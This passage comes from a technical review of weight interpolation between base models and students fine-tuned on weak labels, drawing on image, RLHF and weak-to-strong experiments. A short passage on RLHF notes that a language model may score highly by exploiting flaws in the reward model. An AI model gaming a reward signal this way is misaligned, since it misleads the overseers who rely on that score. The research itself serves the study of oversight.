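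If the head's weights start at zero, accuracy can jump as soon as the mixing weight α rises above zero. Let h(x) be the features that the rest of the network passes to the head, and let w1 be the student's head weights. At mixing weight α, the head is αw1 and the yes/no score is αw1·h(x). At α = 0 every score is zero. Multiplying a score by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so even at α = 0.001 the answers are those of the student's fully trained head applied to almost unchanged base features. The model just after the jump therefore already contains a head trained on the supervisor's mistakes.

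For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues started the head from the base model's output weights for "0" and "1", which avoids both problems if the prompt asks for one of those tokens. Keeping the original output layer and fine-tuning the model to produce "0" or "1" also works, and adds no head.

### Small peaks without weak labels

Kiss and colleagues found accuracy peaks between reordered image networks, with no weak labels involved. They trained 100 networks at each of three widths, paired them up, and chose the mixing coefficient on training data. Interpolation raised test accuracy by an average of 0.053, 0.118 and 0.181 percentage points for networks 4, 8 and 16 times the standard width. Without reordering, the same procedure lowered accuracy at every width.

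The peaks were close to the ends. At 8 times the standard width, the chosen coefficient was only 0.0075, so a search in steps of 0.1 would miss it. These pairs aren't a base model and its student, so we can't use the experiment to predict the size of a peak on the weak-label path. But it is a good reason to distrust a peak of one or two tenths of a point as evidence of recovery.

Larger gains also need careful interpretation, because the effect grew when the networks were less accurate. Kiss and colleagues removed 95% of the weights from their widest networks, which cut accuracy from about 94.5% to 74.6%. Moving a tenth of the way toward the partner network then raised accuracy by about 1.5 points. A student trained on weak labels is usually less accurate than the strong ceiling, so it might gain more from averaging because it has more room to improve. It would help to add a second control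 by training another copy of the base model on fewer true labels, until its accuracy matches the student's, and tracing the path to that model too.

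## What has tracing the path shown when the training labels were correct?

Wortsman and colleagues traced this path because fine-tuning an image model on one collection of photographs often makes it worse at recognising the same objects in other collections. They worked mainly with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions from the web. CLIP can classify a photograph without fine-tuning by picking the best match among captions such as "a photo of a lemon", so the α = 0 end of the path is already a working classifier. The captions also supply the starting weights of the output layer, which avoids the problems of a random or zero head.

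They fine-tuned all of CLIP's weights on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and tested the mixtures on ImageNet and five other datasets that share some of its categories. ImageNet-V2 is an attempt to recreate the original test set. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, ImageNet Sketch contains drawings, and ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that an older classifier got wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent for their main CLIP model.

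| Test set | Base model | Mixture, α = 0.5 | Fine-tuned model | Mixture's lead over the better end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.8 | 86.2 | +0.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 | +2.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 89.4 | 79.8 | +0.4 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 64.7 | 57.9 | +3.8 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 71.1 | 63.3 | +2.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 79.9 | 65.4 | +2.2 |

The equal mixture beats both ends on all six test sets. Every row uses the same α, so the gains don't depend on picking a favourable value for each one. On average over the five shifted sets, the mixture scores 76.9%, compared with 73.4% for the base model and 68.6% for the fine-tuned one. (The paper's headline gain of 4 to 6 points under shift compares the mixture with earlier methods, not with the ends of its own path.)

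Wortsman and colleagues make two observations about these test sets. Accuracy at every α is at least as high as the straight line between the two end accuracies, and some α gives accuracy at least as high as that of the better end. As written, the second observation is always true, because the better end is itself at α = 0 or α = 1, so the real finding is the measured leads in the table.

### Familiar and unfamiliar images

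In the usual weak-label experiment, the student's test questions come from the same source as its training questions, so the closest match in the table is the ImageNet row, where the mixture's lead is only 0.6 points. Most of the larger leads are on images unlike those used for fine-tuning, and fine-tuning had made the model worse on four of the five shifted sets. On ImageNet-A, fine-tuning lowered the score by 12.3 points, and the mixture regained all of them.

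Wortsman and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on each of six other datasets, including car models, textures and food, and tested it on the same kind of image. At α = 0.5, the mixtures beat the fine-tuned models by 0.7 to 2.8 points. This comparison leaves out the base model, so it doesn't establish that the mixtures beat both ends of the path, but it makes the small ImageNet gain look less like an accident.

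When every label is correct, accuracy equals R, the agreement with correct labels, so if a mixture beats the fine-tuned model, moving the weights back toward the base model has raised R. If the same happened on a weak-label path, accuracy would rise even if the mixture kept all of the supervisor's mistakes. Experiments with correct labels cannot measure how quickly a mixture drops copied mistakes.

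Wortsman and colleagues also compared interpolation with other ways of limiting the damage from fine-tuning. Stopping earlier, lowering the learning rate and penalising distance from the base weights all failed to match the best mixtures on both familiar and shifted images. The only alternative that did match them was a running average of the weights during training, which is itself a form of weight averaging. Models trained with two different learning rates could differ by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under shift, so an experimenter looking only at ImageNet accuracy wouldn't have noticed the loss.

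The mixture doesn't always beat the fine-tuned model on familiar images. For a larger image model pretrained on a different dataset, α = 0.8 gained 2.2 points over the fine-tuned model under distribution shift and kept ImageNet accuracy within 0.2 points. That is a good tradeoff for someone who cares about unfamiliar images, but it isn't an interior peak in accuracy on ImageNet, the task the model was trained for.

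### Different mistakes, held with different confidence

To find out where the gains came from, Wortsman and colleagues studied a simpler case in which they trained only CLIP's final linear layer. Mixing the weights is then the same as mixing the outputs, so any gain must come from combining the two models' scores. At α = 0.5, the mixture averaged 75.9% on the shifted sets, compared with 73.4% for the base model and 72.6% for the fine-tuned one. On ImageNet it scored 83.7%, below the fine-tuned model's 85.2%.

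The base and fine-tuned models often disagreed on images that one of them classified correctly, so mixing them could improve accuracy. The base model had wider margins (the gap between a model's highest and second-highest scores) on shifted images, while the fine-tuned model had wider margins on ImageNet. A mixture of their scores therefore tended to follow the model better suited to the image. When the two disagreed, the base model's answer prevailed more often on every shifted set except ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet.

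This pattern led to recovery in the earlier two-item example, but the margins give reason to doubt that the same would happen with weak labels. The student is tested on familiar questions, where fine-tuned models had the wider margins, and training has directly rewarded it for repeating the supervisor's mistakes. It may therefore be wrong by a wide margin on the items that the mixture needs to correct.

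### Right answers from two wrong models

A mixture can also be right when both the base model and the fine-tuned model are wrong. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, sorted the test images into eight groups according to whether the base model, the fine-tuned model and their mixture classified them correctly. They found many images that only the mixture got right, especially in the shifted sets. The mixture was wrong when both models were right on only about 0.5% of each dataset.

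They explain this with spurious features, cues that go with the right answer in training but not reliably elsewhere. Suppose two models must tell dogs, cows and camels apart. Both use the animal's shape, but one also uses the background and the other also uses the fur. A dog with brown fur stands on grass. Grass suggests a cow to one model, and brown fur suggests a camel to the other:

| | Dog | Cow | Camel | Answer |
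|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model using the background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | cow |
| Model using the fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | camel |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | dog |

Averaging halves each misleading cue, while the evidence from shape keeps its full strength because both models use it.

Lin and colleagues' theory extends this to more cues. In one example, two models each have two reliable cues and three spurious ones, with none in common. Each spurious cue breaks with probability p and then points to one of three classes at random, so it points to a particular wrong class with probability p/3. A single model is sure to choose that class when all three of its spurious cues point there. At p = 0.9, the chance of this is 0.3³, or 2.7%. The averaged model has four reliable cues and six spurious ones. It is sure to choose that class only if at least five of the six spurious cues point there, and the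 chance of this is about 1.1%.

This mechanism is much less available on yes/no tasks, which make up most of the weak-label experiments by Burns and colleagues. If both models give the right answer a negative score, every weighted average of those scores is also negative. Interpolating the weights could then produce the right answer only if the score changes nonlinearly along the path. The mechanism is more available on tasks with more possible answers, such as choosing a chess move.

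Another limit is that averaging two networks may not help when both rely on the same cue. Lin and colleagues attached 32 coloured patches to images of handwritten digits. During training, every patch's colour matched the digit, but at test time each match broke with probability p. At p = 0.7, two networks scored 71.1% and 71.8% separately, while averaging their outputs gave 78.6%. The gain vanished when the researchers repeated the test with all 32 patches showing the same colour, which forced both networks to rely on the same cue. At p = 0.4, for instance, the networks scored 64.1% and 64.2%, and their averaged outputs scored 64.1%. The researchers averaged only outputs, not weights, because the networks started from separate random weights.

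This result probably matters most here for weak labels, because it links the benefit of mixing to the source of the errors. For example, a supervisor may mark long answers as correct too often. If the base model doesn't favour long answers, the student learned that preference in fine-tuning, and mixing can reduce it. If the base model already favours them, both models make the mistake for the same reason, and mixing their weights does little.

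The theory also suggests how weight mixing could differ from output mixing. Lin and colleagues model a network as a feature selector followed by a linear classifier. If the weights of both parts are averaged, a feature that both models use has four times the influence of a feature that only one uses, compared with twice the influence if the outputs are averaged. Weight mixing should therefore do better than output mixing when the shared features are mostly reliable, and worse when both models rely on the same misleading features.

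An overconfident fine-tuned model can make the average less accurate. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned version of a smaller CLIP model was right only 37% of the time, but its average confidence was above 70%, so its wrong answers could override the base model's right ones. On some test sets with distribution shift, the mixture did worse than the better of the two models on images that exactly one of them got right.

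To discourage extreme confidence, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned with softened labels and with blends of pairs of training images. Mixing the resulting model with the base model raised average accuracy on the shifted sets from 63.0% to 64.9%. Dividing the original fine-tuned weights by a constant before averaging helped nearly as much, which suggests that overconfidence was a large part of the problem. Burns and colleagues trained their student language models on probabilities, so these students might mix better with their base models than students trained on yes/no labels, though nobody seems to have checked.

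### Birds the model has and hasn't studied

*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Onda, Bailey and Farrell, 2026) traces the full path, though coarsely, for a large CLIP-style model fine-tuned on photographs of 200 kinds of bird. The study tests the model on those birds and on 348 classes from another collection that didn't appear in training. In the name test, the model must match a photograph to the right species name. In the description test, it must match the photograph to a list of features, such as a black crown and yellow underparts, without the name.

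The figures below, in percent, are for a model fine-tuned on names and descriptions together.

| Test | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Best mixture's lead over the better end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, studied birds | 88.75 | 90.82 | 91.47 | 91.49 | 91.16 | +0.33 |
| Descriptions, studied birds | 34.45 | 39.01 | 41.68 | 40.30 | 35.78 | +5.90 |
| Names, new birds | 83.03 | 83.25 | 82.03 | 79.97 | 76.00 | +0.22 |
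| Descriptions, new birds | 13.87 | 15.57 | 17.00 | 16.95 | 15.14 | +1.86 |

Accuracy peaks between the two endpoints, the base and fine-tuned models, on all four tests, but at different values of α and by very different amounts. At α = 0.5, the model keeps its accuracy on the names it was fine-tuned on and regains 6 of the 7 points it lost on new names during fine-tuning. The largest gain is on descriptions of birds seen in fine-tuning, where the interpolated model beats the better endpoint by 5.9 points, though the endpoints are only 1.3 points apart. A second model, fine-tuned on names alone, also peaks between the endpoints on all four tests, beating the better one by 0.4 to 2.3 points.

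The smaller peaks are unreliable. Onda and colleagues used one training run per model, one pretrained network and five values of α. Both sets of results include the unmodified base model at α = 0, and its scores differ by up to 0.1 points between them. By comparison, a lead of 0.22 points on new names is negligible. The gains on descriptions are much too large to dismiss on these grounds, though they could still vary between training runs.

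The experiment also allows a partial comparison with early stopping. For the model trained on names alone, the best mixture reached 15.06% on descriptions of new birds, while the same kind of model reached about 15.6% or more at some point during training. Both figures are the best values picked afterwards, and the earlier checkpoint may have done worse on other tests. Still, Wortsman and colleagues' finding that interpolation beats intermediate checkpoints may not hold for every ability.

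Onda and colleagues use interpolation to test whether the damage from specialising can be undone, and in this case much of it could be. However, the model had not been trained on wrong species names, so the damage was the loss of an ability that training had neglected.

### Language models trained on preferences

Most evidence on language models comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a reward model to people's choices between replies, then train the language model to produce replies that score highly. This often makes the language model worse at other things, a loss researchers call the alignment tax.

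In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured this loss in OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open language model. They first trained it to follow instructions, then repeatedly sampled several replies to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the reply with the highest reward. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

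They then averaged the weights from before and after RLHF. For a given reward, the averaged models kept more of their other abilities than nearly every alternative, including early stopping, low-rank adapters and penalties for moving away from the starting weights. Averaging also beat replaying pretraining data on two of the three groups of benchmarks, even when the replayed data was up to four times the size of the RLHF data. But like the other methods, averaging gave up some reward, so the path as a whole is mostly a trade between reward and other abilities.

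When the researchers averaged only the first 8 of the 26 layers and left the rest at their RLHF values, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved. They suggest that early layers hold basic features, such as representations of words, that many tasks share, so combining two versions of these features helps with all of those tasks. If the same is true after training on weak labels, using a single α for every layer could miss a peak that a separate α for the early layers would reveal.

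Lin and colleagues gave three blocks of layers their own mixing weights, averaging 0.2, in Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained on preferences. Its win rate against GPT-4, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 8.10% to 9.32%, and its reading score rose from 37.47 to 38.93. Common sense and translation scores improved slightly. These comparisons are only with the preference-trained model, so they don't establish that the mixture also beats the starting model on reading.

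The researchers recommend setting α to 0.2, which they say doesn't hurt the reward. This is puzzling because α in the paper's formula is the share of the RLHF change that remains, so the mixture would keep only a fifth of that change. The recommendation would be less surprising if 0.2 were the share of the starting model. Anyone reusing the number should check which model's share it refers to.

This experiment is closer to weak supervision than the work on images, because a reward model makes mistakes that the language model can learn. But for OpenLLaMA-3B the researchers measured success with a reward score. A reply that exploited a flaw in the reward model would count as good, so the results can't show whether the replies improved or just exploited those flaws more. The starting point was also an instruction-tuned model rather than a base model, so moving back along the path doesn't remove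 all the effects of fine-tuning.

### Stepping back between rounds, and stepping further out

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) builds weight averaging into RLHF. RLHF usually penalizes a model when its output probabilities move away from those of its starting point, which protects earlier knowledge but limits the reward. WARP tries to improve this trade-off by merging models at three stages, one of which interpolates the trained model back toward its initial weights. The result can serve as the starting point for another round of training.

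*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) gives the rule for this step. If round k − 1 started from weights $\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1}$ and ended at $\theta^{\text{end}}_{k-1}$, the next round starts from

$$\theta^{\text{start}}_{k} = (1-\eta)\,\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1} + \eta\,\theta^{\text{end}}_{k-1}.$$

Here η does the same job as α. At η = 1, each round starts from the model the last round produced. The paper warns that this can leave the model with too little variety in its replies to keep improving, and that the model may be unable to unlearn bad behaviour from earlier rounds. A smaller η discards part of each round's change. This is appealing for weak labels because a developer could undo some of the effect of one batch before training on the next. But the mixture is only the starting point for the next round, so a good model at the end of that round wouldn't prove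 that the mixture was more accurate than the two models it came from.

The best mixing weight may also lie beyond the fine-tuned end. ExPO, a method from 2024, extends the weight change between an instruction-tuned model and its preference-trained version, which means setting α above 1. This makes sense if training stopped before the model had learned all it could from the preferences. With weak labels, a longer step would usually strengthen the mistakes the student copied along with its skill, but it could still raise accuracy if R rose enough to outweigh the rise in W. If accuracy is highest at α = 1, it is therefore worth trying a few values above 1 before concluding that the student is the best model on the line.

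## How much truth does training on weak labels lose?

Apart from any general benefit of averaging, a mixture can only regain accuracy that the student lost by training on weak labels. Burns and colleagues estimated that loss in 2023 by testing students against the true labels throughout training.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

On the chatbot preference task, the students trained for one epoch, a single pass over the data. Ground-truth accuracy typically rose throughout when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, but when it was much larger, accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall well before the epoch ended. Burns and colleagues think the larger student was overfitting to its supervisor, learning errors that carry over to new questions. Ordinary overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples, can't explain the fall, because the student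 had seen each example at most once.

They then picked the training step with the highest ground-truth accuracy. They call this cheating, since a developer without true labels couldn't do it. On chatbot preferences, the best step had a PGR about 5 percentage points higher than the final model. On the language tasks, where students trained for two epochs, the best step was about 15 points above the final model and about 10 points above a student stopped based on its accuracy on held-out weak labels. Stopping on weak labels therefore already recovers about 5 of the 15 points, so it matters which student is used for the α = 1 end.

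These gains are fairly small when measured in accuracy. In the earlier example, the supervisor scores 80% and the student 84%. If the strong ceiling is 90%, the student's PGR is 0.40. Raising its PGR by 15 points brings its accuracy to 85.5%, while raising it by 5 points brings its accuracy only to 84.5%. If 46 of every 1,000 answers changed between the two models, as in that example, it would take about 7,400 test items for the half-point gain in accuracy to reach two standard deviations.

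Picking the best training step by noisy test scores overstates the gain, just as picking the best mixing weight does. Suppose checkpoints from ten steps are equally accurate, and each measured score has an independent random error of about half a percentage point. The highest score will be about 0.8 points too high on average, which is 8 points of PGR if the supervisor and ceiling are ten points apart. Averaging over many tasks doesn't remove this bias, because it is always upward.

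Some evidence suggests that most of the gain on language tasks is real. Burns and colleagues also trained students with the confidence loss described earlier, in which the student learns partly from its own yes/no answers. For large gaps between supervisor and student, using true labels rather than weak labels to choose when to stop gained about 15 points of PGR with plain training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. If the measurements were about equally noisy in both cases, noise explains at most 5 of the 15 points. The 5-point gain on chatbot preferences has no such check, so it is less certain.

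The confidence loss also shows that early stopping doesn't recover everything. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. That is a much larger gain than the best stopping step offers, though it came from changing the training rather than from undoing part of it. (Several standard ways of restraining the student's weights gave no significant improvement.)

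*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in a simplified network with plenty of data, the student fits every correctly labelled training example early in training, while its overall training loss is still large. Accuracy might therefore peak early, because the student can learn the correct labels before it learns the wrong ones. However, the paper also finds that when training data are finite, the student can beat its supervisor without early stopping.

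### How many mistakes the student copies

A more direct way to measure the cost is to count how often the student gives the supervisor's answer. Burns and colleagues found that total agreement was consistently high with plain training, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. This means that the student shares some of the supervisor's mistakes. In the earlier notation, total agreement is A = qR + (1 − q)W. Since R can't exceed 1,

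$$W \ge \frac{A-q}{1-q}.$$

The student in the worked example agrees with its 80% accurate supervisor on 88% of items, so it must share at least 40% of the supervisor's mistakes. (It actually shares 60%.)

Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, even though all were trained to imitate the supervisor and the larger ones had more capacity to do so. Total agreement with the supervisor also fell with student size on chess puzzles and chatbot preferences. These results are compatible with the finding that overfitting is worst when the student is much larger than its supervisor, because overfitting is measured by comparing one student at different times. A large student can lose more accuracy from its peak than a small student and still share fewer of the supervisor's mistakes at the end.

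The trend with size gives some support to moving the weights back toward the base model. If a large model finds the supervisor's mistakes harder to fit than the task, it may reproduce those mistakes by narrower margins, so a small move back could flip them. The same trend appears in cross-entropy loss, which depends on the model's probabilities as well as its final answers. This fits the idea that larger students also give the supervisor's wrong answers less probability.

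A large student may copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than a small one, which limits the possible gain from interpolation. Suppose the supervisor gets 200 of 1,000 items wrong, and W, the share of those mistakes that the student repeats, is 0.60 for a small student and 0.40 for a large one. The large student then repeats only 80 mistakes instead of 120. Those 80 may also be the hardest to remove, because a capable model still learned them. In early experiments, Burns and colleagues found that students generalised better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate.

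### Mistakes the student would have made anyway

Counting shared mistakes as copied mistakes can overstate copying, since the student may give the supervisor's wrong answer simply because it doesn't know the right one. Two language models tend to find the same questions hard, and a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. A student about the same size as its supervisor would share many of its mistakes even if both had learned only from true labels.

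This also complicates the trend with size. Larger models are more capable, so they should share fewer of a small model's mistakes whatever labels they are trained on. To separate this effect from copying, an experimenter needs to measure how often the strong ceiling makes the same mistakes, because it wasn't trained on the weak labels and can't have copied mistakes from them. The agreement plots by Burns and colleagues don't include this comparison.

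*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures this loss in newer models. The researchers trained students with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors with 1 to 3 billion, using 12 pairs of models and 15 of the language tasks. The students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for the supervisors and 86.3% for the models trained on true labels. The students therefore recovered about 0.46 of the gap between the supervisors and the models trained on true labels (the PGR), similar to the 2023 results for GPT-4.

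The researchers then split the test items by whether the supervisor and the truth-trained model got them right. At least one of the two was right on 89.2% of items, and that figure is enough to calculate the size of each group. The table gives the averages as counts per 1,000 items.

| Supervisor | Truth-trained model | Items | Student's accuracy on them | Items the student gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
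| right | right | 763 | 97.2% | 21 |
| right | wrong | 29 | 42.2% | 17 |
| wrong | right | 100 | 71.9% | 28 |
| wrong | wrong | 108 | 12.2% | 95 |

The student shares about 123 of the supervisor's 208 mistakes, so W is about 0.59. But the model trained on true labels also gets 95 of those 123 items wrong. Training on true labels would have avoided only the other 28, less than a quarter. The student would therefore probably have made most of the shared mistakes even without imitating the supervisor.

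Even the 28 may be partly due to chance. The researchers found that training the same model on a different random half of the true labels changes about 10% of its answers, so a second truth-trained model would also miss some of those 100 items. Comparing totals reduces this problem. The truth-trained model makes 108 of the supervisor's 208 mistakes (a W of 0.52), and the student makes only about 15 more. A mixture that removed those extra mistakes without losing any correct answers would gain 1.5 percentage points in accuracy.

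This estimate is rough because the counts in the table imply that the student is 83.9% accurate, rather than the reported 82.5%. The two figures differ because the researchers averaged each group's accuracy over tasks in which the groups have different sizes. If the 14 errors missing from the table were all on items the supervisor got wrong, the excess would be about 29 instead of 15, and the possible gain would be 2.9 points.

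The earlier example of recovery now looks optimistic. Its student, with R = 0.95 and W = 0.60, is very similar to the average student here, but its successful mixture had a W of 0.45, lower than the truth-trained model's 0.52. To match that, a real mixture would need to correct some mistakes that remain even after training on true labels. This would be hard, though not impossible, since the base model may contain knowledge that fine-tuning obscures.

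Moving the weights back toward the base model could also lose what the supervisor taught correctly. The student was right on 42.2% of the items that the supervisor got right and the truth-trained model got wrong, compared with only 12.2% of the items that both got wrong. The student therefore seems to have learned something from its supervisor that true labels alone didn't bring out. The strong ceiling also isn't a strict upper limit on accuracy.

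Among items that the supervisor got wrong and the truth-trained model got right, the student was right on 56% of those it had trained on and 71.9% of new ones. The student therefore repeats many of the wrong labels it has seen without making the same mistake on new questions. Testing the interpolated models on training items would make the damage, and perhaps the recovery, look larger than it is.

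The experiment probably understates copying in plain training, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* used the confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues had found mainly reduces agreement with the supervisor's mistakes. The researchers also dropped three weak supervisors because, on some tasks, their labels made the student less accurate than it was at the start. Weak labels did the most damage in those cases, and moving back toward the base model would most obviously help there.

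### Truth that remains inside the student

A student that answers wrongly may also still have the information needed to get the answer right. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a frozen network's final internal activations. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained with true labels on the base model reached 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model on true labels reached 82%. A probe trained with true labels on a model already fine-tuned on weak labels reached 78%, noticeably better than the student's own answers.

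So training on weak labels made the correct answer easier to read from the network, even though the student's output didn't fully use it. Some of the lost accuracy may come from how the last layer uses the features rather than damage to the features.

This is a problem for interpolation with a single α, because moving the whole network back toward the base model weakens the supervisor's influence on the last layer but also undoes part of the improvement in the features. A separate mixing weight for the last layer might work better. The probe results can't establish whether it would, because the probe learned from true labels which features to use.

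### Results from open models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the basic experiment with two openly available models. It trained Llama 3 8B on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters. The researchers excluded four of their 25 datasets because every model was almost perfect on them. Llama outperformed Qwen on all 21 others.

They measured ranking accuracy, so a shifted cut-off can't explain the gains. They also chose when to stop training each student based on its performance on held-out weak labels, which should already have prevented some overfitting.

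The size of the gain and the effect of the confidence loss both varied strongly between datasets. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant. EleutherAI also had each student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the new labels. Two rounds of this didn't consistently help, even though the new labels should have contained fewer mistakes because the student was better than its supervisor.

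The researchers suggest that plain training may already draw out nearly everything the larger model knows about these tasks. If so, a mixture can regain little. But this conclusion is tentative and rests on one pair of models, and a different method could still work even though several have failed. They also point out that in the GPT-4 experiments, the confidence loss had little effect at this scale and helped most when the gap between supervisor and student was much larger.

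According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students trained on weak labels still do worse than models trained on true labels in more recent work. The gap can be large when students must write out solutions instead of choosing between two answers. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), Shi, Cheng and colleagues used small chat models to supervise base models about nine times their size on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and MATH, a set of harder ones. The ceilings in the table follow from their reported accuracies and PGRs.

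| Student and test | Student's accuracy | Strong ceiling | Accuracy lost | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 75.2% | 80.4% | 5.2 points | 7% |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 62.4% | 75.7% | 13.3 points | 51% |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 16.8% | 19.6% | 2.8 points | 66% |

PGR doesn't tell us how much accuracy there is to regain. DeepSeek recovers half of the gap on GSM8K and still loses 13.3 points, because its supervisor was so much worse than the ceiling. Llama recovers almost none of the gap but loses only 5.2 points. (Llama's PGR on MATH was 36%, but the accuracies reported for it don't fit together well enough to calculate the loss.)

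Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting to wrong labels. To test this, they sampled ten answers from the supervisor for each question and trained the student only on questions it answered consistently. PGR rose to 99%, 83% and 120% in the three cases above. This is good evidence that the supervisor's less reliable labels caused much of the loss, although the filter also changed the mix of questions. Interpolation may not achieve the same gains, because the filter removes doubtful labels before training, while α scales back everything the student learned from both good and bad labels.

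The PGR of 120% again means a student can beat its strong ceiling. Here, the chat model's worked solutions may have been better training material than the solutions supplied with the dataset.

### Why the best checkpoint isn't a point on the path

Early stopping raises performance gap recovered (PGR) by 5 to 15 points. This is the closest thing to a measurement of how much interpolating back toward the base model could regain, but it comes from training checkpoints, which generally don't lie on the straight line between the base and fine-tuned weights.

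A simple case shows why this matters. When small gradient steps train a linear model on squared error, the weights move independently along certain fixed directions. After time t, the share of the eventual change made along a direction with learning rate λ is

$$1-e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Suppose the task lies along a direction with λ = 5, the supervisor's mistakes lie along one with λ = 1, and training continues until the changes along both directions are almost complete.

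| Model | Share of the task change kept | Share of the mistake change kept |
|---|---|---|
| Training stopped at t = 0.5 | 92% | 39% |
| Mixture at α = 0.92 | 92% | 92% |
| Mixture at α = 0.39 | 39% | 39% |

Stopping training early avoids most of the weak labels' mistakes and keeps most of the skill, because the model learns the task faster than it learns the mistakes. Interpolation can't separate the two this way, because α scales both weight changes equally. It can still correct mistakes, but only if their margins are narrow enough that the wrong answers flip before the right ones do.

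If the two learning rates were swapped, stopping early would keep most of the mistakes and lose most of the skill, while the mixtures would not change. Interpolation could then do better than any checkpoint. The early-stopping gain is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what a mixture can regain. In the earlier comparisons with correct labels, too, neither method always did better.

An experimenter who saves checkpoints can measure how far each one is from the path. For a checkpoint with weights θt, the closest point on the line has

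$$\alpha_t = \frac{(\theta_t-\theta_0)\cdot(\theta_1-\theta_0)}{\lVert\theta_1-\theta_0\rVert^2}.$$

If the most accurate checkpoint is very close to θ(αt) and the two models give nearly the same answers, interpolation should recover much of the gain from early stopping. If the checkpoint is far from θ(αt), the interpolated model has to be tested separately.

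## When does theory predict that a mixture beats both ends?

Whether a mixture beats both ends depends mainly on how closely the base model's errors resemble those of the fine-tuned student. For squared error, there is an exact condition that assumes scores change linearly along the path between the two models, which is roughly true when fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly.

### Overlapping errors

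Let e0 be the base model's error on a question, meaning its score minus the correct score, and let e1 be the student's error. The mixture's error is then (1 − α)e0 + αe1. Write |e0|² and |e1|² for the two models' average squared errors over all questions, and ⟨e0, e1⟩ for the average product of their errors. This product is the overlap. It is large when both models are wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The mixture's average squared error is

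$$(1-\alpha)^2|e_0|^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\langle e_0,e_1\rangle + \alpha^2|e_1|^2.$$

This is a parabola in α, and its lowest point is at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\langle e_0,\,e_0-e_1\rangle}{|e_0-e_1|^2} = \frac{|e_0|^2-\langle e_0,e_1\rangle}{|e_0|^2+|e_1|^2-2\langle e_0,e_1\rangle}.$$

The denominator is positive unless the two models are identical. So α* is above 0 when the overlap is smaller than |e0|², and below 1 when the overlap is smaller than |e1|². A mixture beats both ends exactly when the overlap is smaller than both squared errors.

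Suppose the base model's squared error is 1 and the student's is 0.5.

| Overlap | α* | Squared error at α* | Does a mixture beat both ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.42 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.49 | yes, barely |
| 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.47 | no |

In the last row, the lowest point lies beyond the student, in the region that methods like ExPO search. Every mixture between the two models is worse than the student.

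Dividing the overlap by the student's squared error makes the condition more intuitive. With an overlap of 0.2, the ratio is 0.4, so on questions where the student's score is 1 too high, the base model's score tends to be only 0.4 too high, and moving toward the base model helps. With an overlap of 0.6, the base model's score tends to be 1.2 too high on the same questions. Both models make this error, but fine-tuning has reduced it, so moving toward the base model brings some of it back.

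Both situations can arise with weak labels. The student may copy a mistake from its supervisor that the base model doesn't make, which keeps the overlap low. Fine-tuning may also correct a base model's mistake only partly, which raises the overlap because the student is still wrong in the same way, just by less.

Economists have used this formula since 1969 to combine forecasts. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, study when the best weight falls outside the range from 0 to 1. For unbiased forecasts, this happens when the correlation between the two forecasts is higher than the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. In the table's example, that ratio is about 0.71.

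They also warn that the best weight is unstable when the forecasts are highly correlated and about equally accurate. A lightly fine-tuned student and its base model could easily be in this position. If their squared errors are 0.50 and 0.55, α* is 0.78 with an overlap of 0.48 and 1.33 with an overlap of 0.51. But the choice of weight matters little here, since in both cases the error at α* is less than 1% below the student's.

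A rough choice of α can also work when the gain from mixing is larger. With an overlap of 0.2, every mixing weight between about 0.45 and 1 beats both ends, and the equal mixture has a squared error of 0.475. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) notes that estimated optimal weights perform poorly in practice and that simple combinations often do better. This range of workable weights may partly explain that long-standing puzzle in forecasting.

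### Lower squared error without more correct answers

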